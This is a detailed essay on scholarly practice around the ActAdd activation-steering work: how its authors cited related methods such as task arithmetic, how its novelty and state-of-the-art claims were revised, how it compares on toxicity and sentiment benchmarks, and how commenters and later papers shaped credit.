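> In task arithmetic, Ilharco et al. (2022) subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and add a multiple of the difference back to the original. Activation addition applies the same arithmetic to activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It needs two prompts, whereas task arithmetic needs a dataset and a training run. This post does not test which method steers better.

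This takes four sentences and covers the similarity, the difference, why someone might care and what remains unknown. Most other works need far less, but a bare list doesn't help readers. *How (and how not) to present related work*, a 2024 piece of writing advice, describes the common mistake as a "laundry list" of who did what, often in date order, which ChatGPT can now produce from the abstracts. Grouping papers by how they differ from the new method avoids this, and the subheadings Turner added to the appendix partly do this.

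The closest one or two comparisons belong near the top, next to the claim of novelty, because that is the part most people read. The rest can go at the end. Turner's group sensibly put a short summary first and a full review in an appendix, but they left task arithmetic in a footnote. It also helps to write out titles and authors' names. Habryka noted that a browser's text search doesn't search the addresses behind links, so a reader who searches for a paper by its web address won't find it.

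A writer who claims to be first should specify the operation and the kind of model, and admit that the search was limited. For ActAdd, the claim could have read, "To our knowledge, as of May 2023, this is the first work to steer a text-writing model by adding the difference between its activations on two prompts." The same limits should apply wherever the claim appears. In the May post, the opening line about a "new scalable way" of interacting with models has a footnote with the concession to earlier work, but the phrase "brand new way" in the conclusion has no such footnote.

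Authors should also mark later changes in the post itself. Turner described his edits in replies to readers, but the appendix doesn't show which parts he added, so it is now hard to tell which version the critics read. The team handled the method's new name better, adding a note dated 21 June 2023 to explain that they no longer used "algebraic value editing". A similar note could have recorded the new paragraph on task arithmetic and linked to the comment that prompted it. They did credit a reader called Measure in the main text for noticing that some strange next-word predictions made sense as continuations of "wedding".

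### How to write a useful comment about earlier work

Dan H later gave a better version of his first comment, saying it would ideally have asked the authors to "more thoroughly compare to (apparently) very related works such as", followed by the titles. His original request for ten or more works led Habryka to count citations, and several replies went by before anyone discussed task arithmetic itself.

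The comment on Geva and colleagues is a good example to follow. The reader gave the title, summarized the finding in a sentence, and explained that the researchers had picked their directions by hand. Turner's group could have checked the comment against their claim in a few minutes. Another reader suggested the concept algebra paper and disclosed that it came from their own lab. They also used the paper to propose a reason why some activation additions fail, so Turner's group could test the idea as well as cite the paper.

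Critics can also help by quoting the sentence that needs changing and suggesting a replacement. jsteinhardt's long comment quoted the wording he thought misleading, and his description of the work as well-explored ideas adapted to a new use could have gone into the post almost unchanged. He also began by saying what he liked about the post. Turner responded far more warmly than he had to the earlier complaint about LessWrong's standards, and said he might reply to the specific points later. When critics take that much trouble, authors should go through the points one by one and say which they accept, including any they decide not to act on.

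## Testing and crediting when the post becomes a paper

Some readers of the post wanted ActAdd tested directly against other methods. The paper based on the post eventually included such tests, though not the one against task arithmetic, and the results led Turner's group to withdraw their strongest claim about performance.

### How the claims changed

In the first version of the preprint, from August 2023, Turner's group named Subramani and colleagues in the abstract and wrote that this team and Hernandez and colleagues had "pioneered" activation engineering. In the abstract of an early version titled *Activation Addition*, they also explained that the two earlier teams had learned their steering vectors, whereas ActAdd computes them. Someone who read only that abstract would have known that steering vectors already existed and what was new about ActAdd's.

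By the fifth version, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made stronger claims for the method and explained less about its predecessors. In the abstract, they reported state-of-the-art results on reducing toxic text and turning negative text positive. They still cited Subramani and colleagues there, but only after the words "steering vector", apparently as a reference for the term.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues dropped the performance claim in a text prepared for ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, and wrote that ActAdd "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art). They also changed the fifth version's description of the method as "preserving" performance on unrelated tasks to "sometimes preserving". The ICLR text is evidently later than the fifth version, because in it they attribute that version's models to "earlier versions" and explain that ActAdd "initially" seemed to be state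 of the art. Gavin Leech, a co-author, has put the text on his website and lists the work as a preprint.

The ICLR text also omits the post's claim to be the first to steer without optimization, and says only that ActAdd doesn't need any. A shorter summary on Leech's website keeps a trace of the old claim, calling ActAdd "the first? alignment method" to need no training data or gradient descent (the question mark is in the original). However, the group did list introducing activation engineering, by unifying earlier literature, among their contributions. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that two other teams pioneered it, unless they meant that they had introduced only the name.

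The paper's best addition on earlier work is a table, which the group included from the first version. In the ICLR text, it sorts methods by how researchers obtain the vector and whether they apply it to weights or activations. Task arithmetic is in the weights column, and ActAdd shares a cell with Inference-Time Intervention, the other group's method from June 2023. Readers of the post had struggled to find this comparison, and the table makes it easy to see. However, it wrongly puts Hernandez and colleagues' method among those that run a gradient search for every query, although they trained their map once and could then apply it to new descriptions.

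### What the comparisons found

The fifth version's claim about sentiment relied on comparing results from different models. ActAdd turned negative text positive 66.9% of the time on Meta's LLaMA-3. The strongest rival was PreADD, which compares a model's next-word predictions with and without an added instruction and adjusts the output by the difference. On OPT, an older Meta model, PreADD succeeded 62.4% of the time and ActAdd 56.4%. For turning positive text negative, ActAdd's best result was 43.2%, against 63.1% for PreADD. The group also took some of the rival results from another team's paper, which used different settings for generating text.

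For the ICLR text, Turner and colleagues compared the methods on the same 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 3. To measure toxicity, they had the model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and material from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. An automatic scorer rated the output. For sentiment, they had the model continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment to each review's opening, and a classifier judged whether it had succeeded.

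The numbers in brackets are perplexities, which here measure how unnatural a language model finds the steered text.

| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | .127 (16.0) | .323 (19.3) | 20.7% (17.2) | 20.0% (18.5) |
| Prompting | not reported | not reported | 26.5% (17.9) | 24.6% (18.4) |
| ActAdd | .101 (20.4) | .305 (48.0) | 39.5% (29.2) | 34.9% (29.3) |
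| PreADD | .099 (16.7) | .234 (19.3) | 42.0% (19.3) | 33.9% (19.1) |
| Language model arithmetic with a classifier | .090 (16.1) | .205 (18.7) | 47.1% (17.0) | 45.9% (17.5) |

Language model arithmetic, which combines the predictions of several models, did best on all four tests and barely affected fluency. ActAdd cut toxicity by 20% on RealToxicityPrompts, which put it third of the six methods. On /pol/ it cut toxicity by only 6%, the least of the six, and made the text far less fluent. It changed sentiment more often than prompting did, but again made the text clearly less fluent.

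The group explained that stronger methods had come out since ActAdd first seemed to lead. That is only part of the explanation, because the fifth version's sentiment table already included PreADD. On the same model, PreADD beat ActAdd clearly on /pol/ and narrowly on two other tests, and it lost narrowly on the fourth.

ActAdd might have done better with lower settings. The group usually searched layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20, and the toxicity and sentiment tests used the lowest value in each range. When the best setting is at the edge of a search, a better one may lie outside it. A smaller coefficient would probably have damaged fluency less, though it might also have reduced toxicity less.

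The method worked well for changing the topic, which was the main thing the post had shown. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. On a test of 29,774 factual sentences, steering barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top predictions. This supports the post's claim that a vector can change the topic without damaging the model's general abilities, but the perplexities above show that the claim doesn't hold for every vector and task.

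These results don't include task arithmetic, the comparison readers had asked for. Ilharco and colleagues had also reduced toxicity, but in a different model and on a different test, so their figures aren't comparable with ActAdd's. None of the other methods in the ICLR comparison steers by changing activations. Prompting changes the input, and the rest adjust the model's predictions for the next word. The results therefore help someone who wants less toxic text to choose a tool, but they don't show how a subtracted vector compares with one found by gradient descent. The post had based its claim to novelty on that difference from Subramani and colleagues' work.

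### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting did better in later work than in the ICLR text. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing the many proposed steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, because no common test existed. On Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting steered best and fine-tuning came second. Methods that change activations did worse, including those based on sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into more interpretable parts.

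Turner reported a similar disappointment. He and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models, this time using optimization, and raised scores on the TruthfulQA test by more than 10% while mostly preserving other abilities. On an updated version of the models, prompting worked much better and the vectors no longer beat it, so they ended the project. Turner wrote that steering has targeted uses but is "not a slam-dunk" improvement on the benchmarks they cared about. He also credited Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic, with predicting the outcome better than he had.

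The average score can also hide how erratic steering is. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied a lot between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions. A researcher who uses a single pair, as in ActAdd, can't check this.

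More examples seem to help up to a point. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao and colleagues (2025) found diminishing returns at around 80 samples. They also found that steering was reliable only on inputs like those used to make the vector, and that it raised perplexity, though larger models degraded less. This fits the ICLR results, where one vector built from two words did reasonably well on one toxicity test and poorly on the other. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also reports that many steering methods are unreliable under more thorough testing.

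ActAdd is still useful as a quick test of whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. But a paper that presents steering as a practical way to control models now needs a strong prompt among its baselines. The one-word prompt in the May post was a reasonable first check, but it would no longer be enough.

### Dating and credit

Inference-Time Intervention came out after the GPT-2-XL post but before the ActAdd preprint, which shows why the date of a forum post can matter. By the usual preprint convention, Inference-Time Intervention came first. Under the stricter conference rule, neither preprint is prior art for the other. The forum post wouldn't count under either rule.

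These rules settle priority, but they are a poor guide to whether one group borrowed from another. The post is useful evidence here because it shows that Turner's group had a working method before the other paper came out. The other group very probably worked independently too, since papers like theirs take months to prepare. In the ICLR text, Turner and colleagues sensibly called the other method similar and said its developers had worked "independently". They also explained that, unlike theirs, it uses trained probes to decide where to apply its vectors, adds the same vector at every position, and needs dozens of examples instead of two.

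The ICLR text is less helpful about representation engineering, a set of steering techniques that Zou and colleagues introduced later in 2023. It says this work "followed" ActAdd and distinguishes ActAdd by the models and tasks it was used on, without explaining whether the methods differ.

In a comment on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner called that post and the GPT-2 work, both by his group, "under-cited/-credited" and asked people to cite them when appropriate. He was prompted by Golden Gate Claude, a temporary version of Anthropic's model that tended to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into any answer. Simon Willison (2024) linked to that demonstration in *Golden Gate Claude* on 24 May 2024, so Turner's comment dates from around then or later.

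Turner had some reason to complain. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, November 2024) traced the development of activation steering through three key papers, including Inference-Time Intervention but not ActAdd. However, Turner's comment also gave his predecessors too little credit. He wrote that he had made his prediction in January 2023, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors", but Subramani and colleagues had steered GPT-2 with such vectors in 2022, as he acknowledged in his own post.

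The name a field adopts can also affect who gets the credit. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the area under Zou and colleagues' term, "representation engineering", instead of "activation engineering", and calls it "a novel paradigm". A reader who traces that term to its origin will find a paper from late 2023, which came after both the May post and the 2022 steering-vector paper. Authors who use the newer name should therefore credit the earlier technique separately.

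### From post to paper

Authors should repeat the literature search before they submit, starting with the comments on their own post. Turner's group added newer methods such as representation engineering to the paper, but the fifth version's reference list omits the work by Geva and colleagues that a reader had described in the comments. That work contradicted the post's claim to be first. The list also omits the 2016 paper on debiasing word embeddings that another reader had suggested. Authors would catch such omissions if they listed every work that commenters mention and noted why the paper does or doesn't cite it.

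The most informative baseline is usually the earlier method that differs in only one important way. For ActAdd, that would be a vector found by gradient descent and added to the same model at the same layer, with the same text generation settings. Task arithmetic and a carefully written prompt would come next. If running all three is too much work, authors can run the first and say that they haven't tested the others. These projects already take a lot of work. Leech, one of seven authors by the ICLR version, records 190 hours on this one.

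When the results weaken a claim, authors need to correct it everywhere it appears. As of May 2026, the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still showed Turner and colleagues' abstract with the state-of-the-art claim, which the group have since withdrawn. Uploading the corrected text as a new version of the preprint, with a note explaining the change, would give other sites an accurate version to copy.

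The preprint should link back to the May post, because readers need the post's date to see that the work came before Inference-Time Intervention. The post now has a note pointing to the preprint, and Leech's page links to the post, the announcement, the code and the conference submission.

Authors can make a post easy to cite by ending it with a ready-made reference that gives the names, title, forum and date. The references in Turner's comment about credit were for the two preprints, so anyone who copies them will date the ideas to August and October 2023 instead of May and March. It's better to offer one reference for the post and another for the paper, and to suggest citing both when the date matters.

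The paper should also credit people who improved it in the comments. The fifth version's acknowledgements thank Habryka, Kwa and an anonymous reviewer for ICML, another machine learning conference. They don't name Dan H or jsteinhardt, although Turner had told jsteinhardt that his comment would probably improve the paper.
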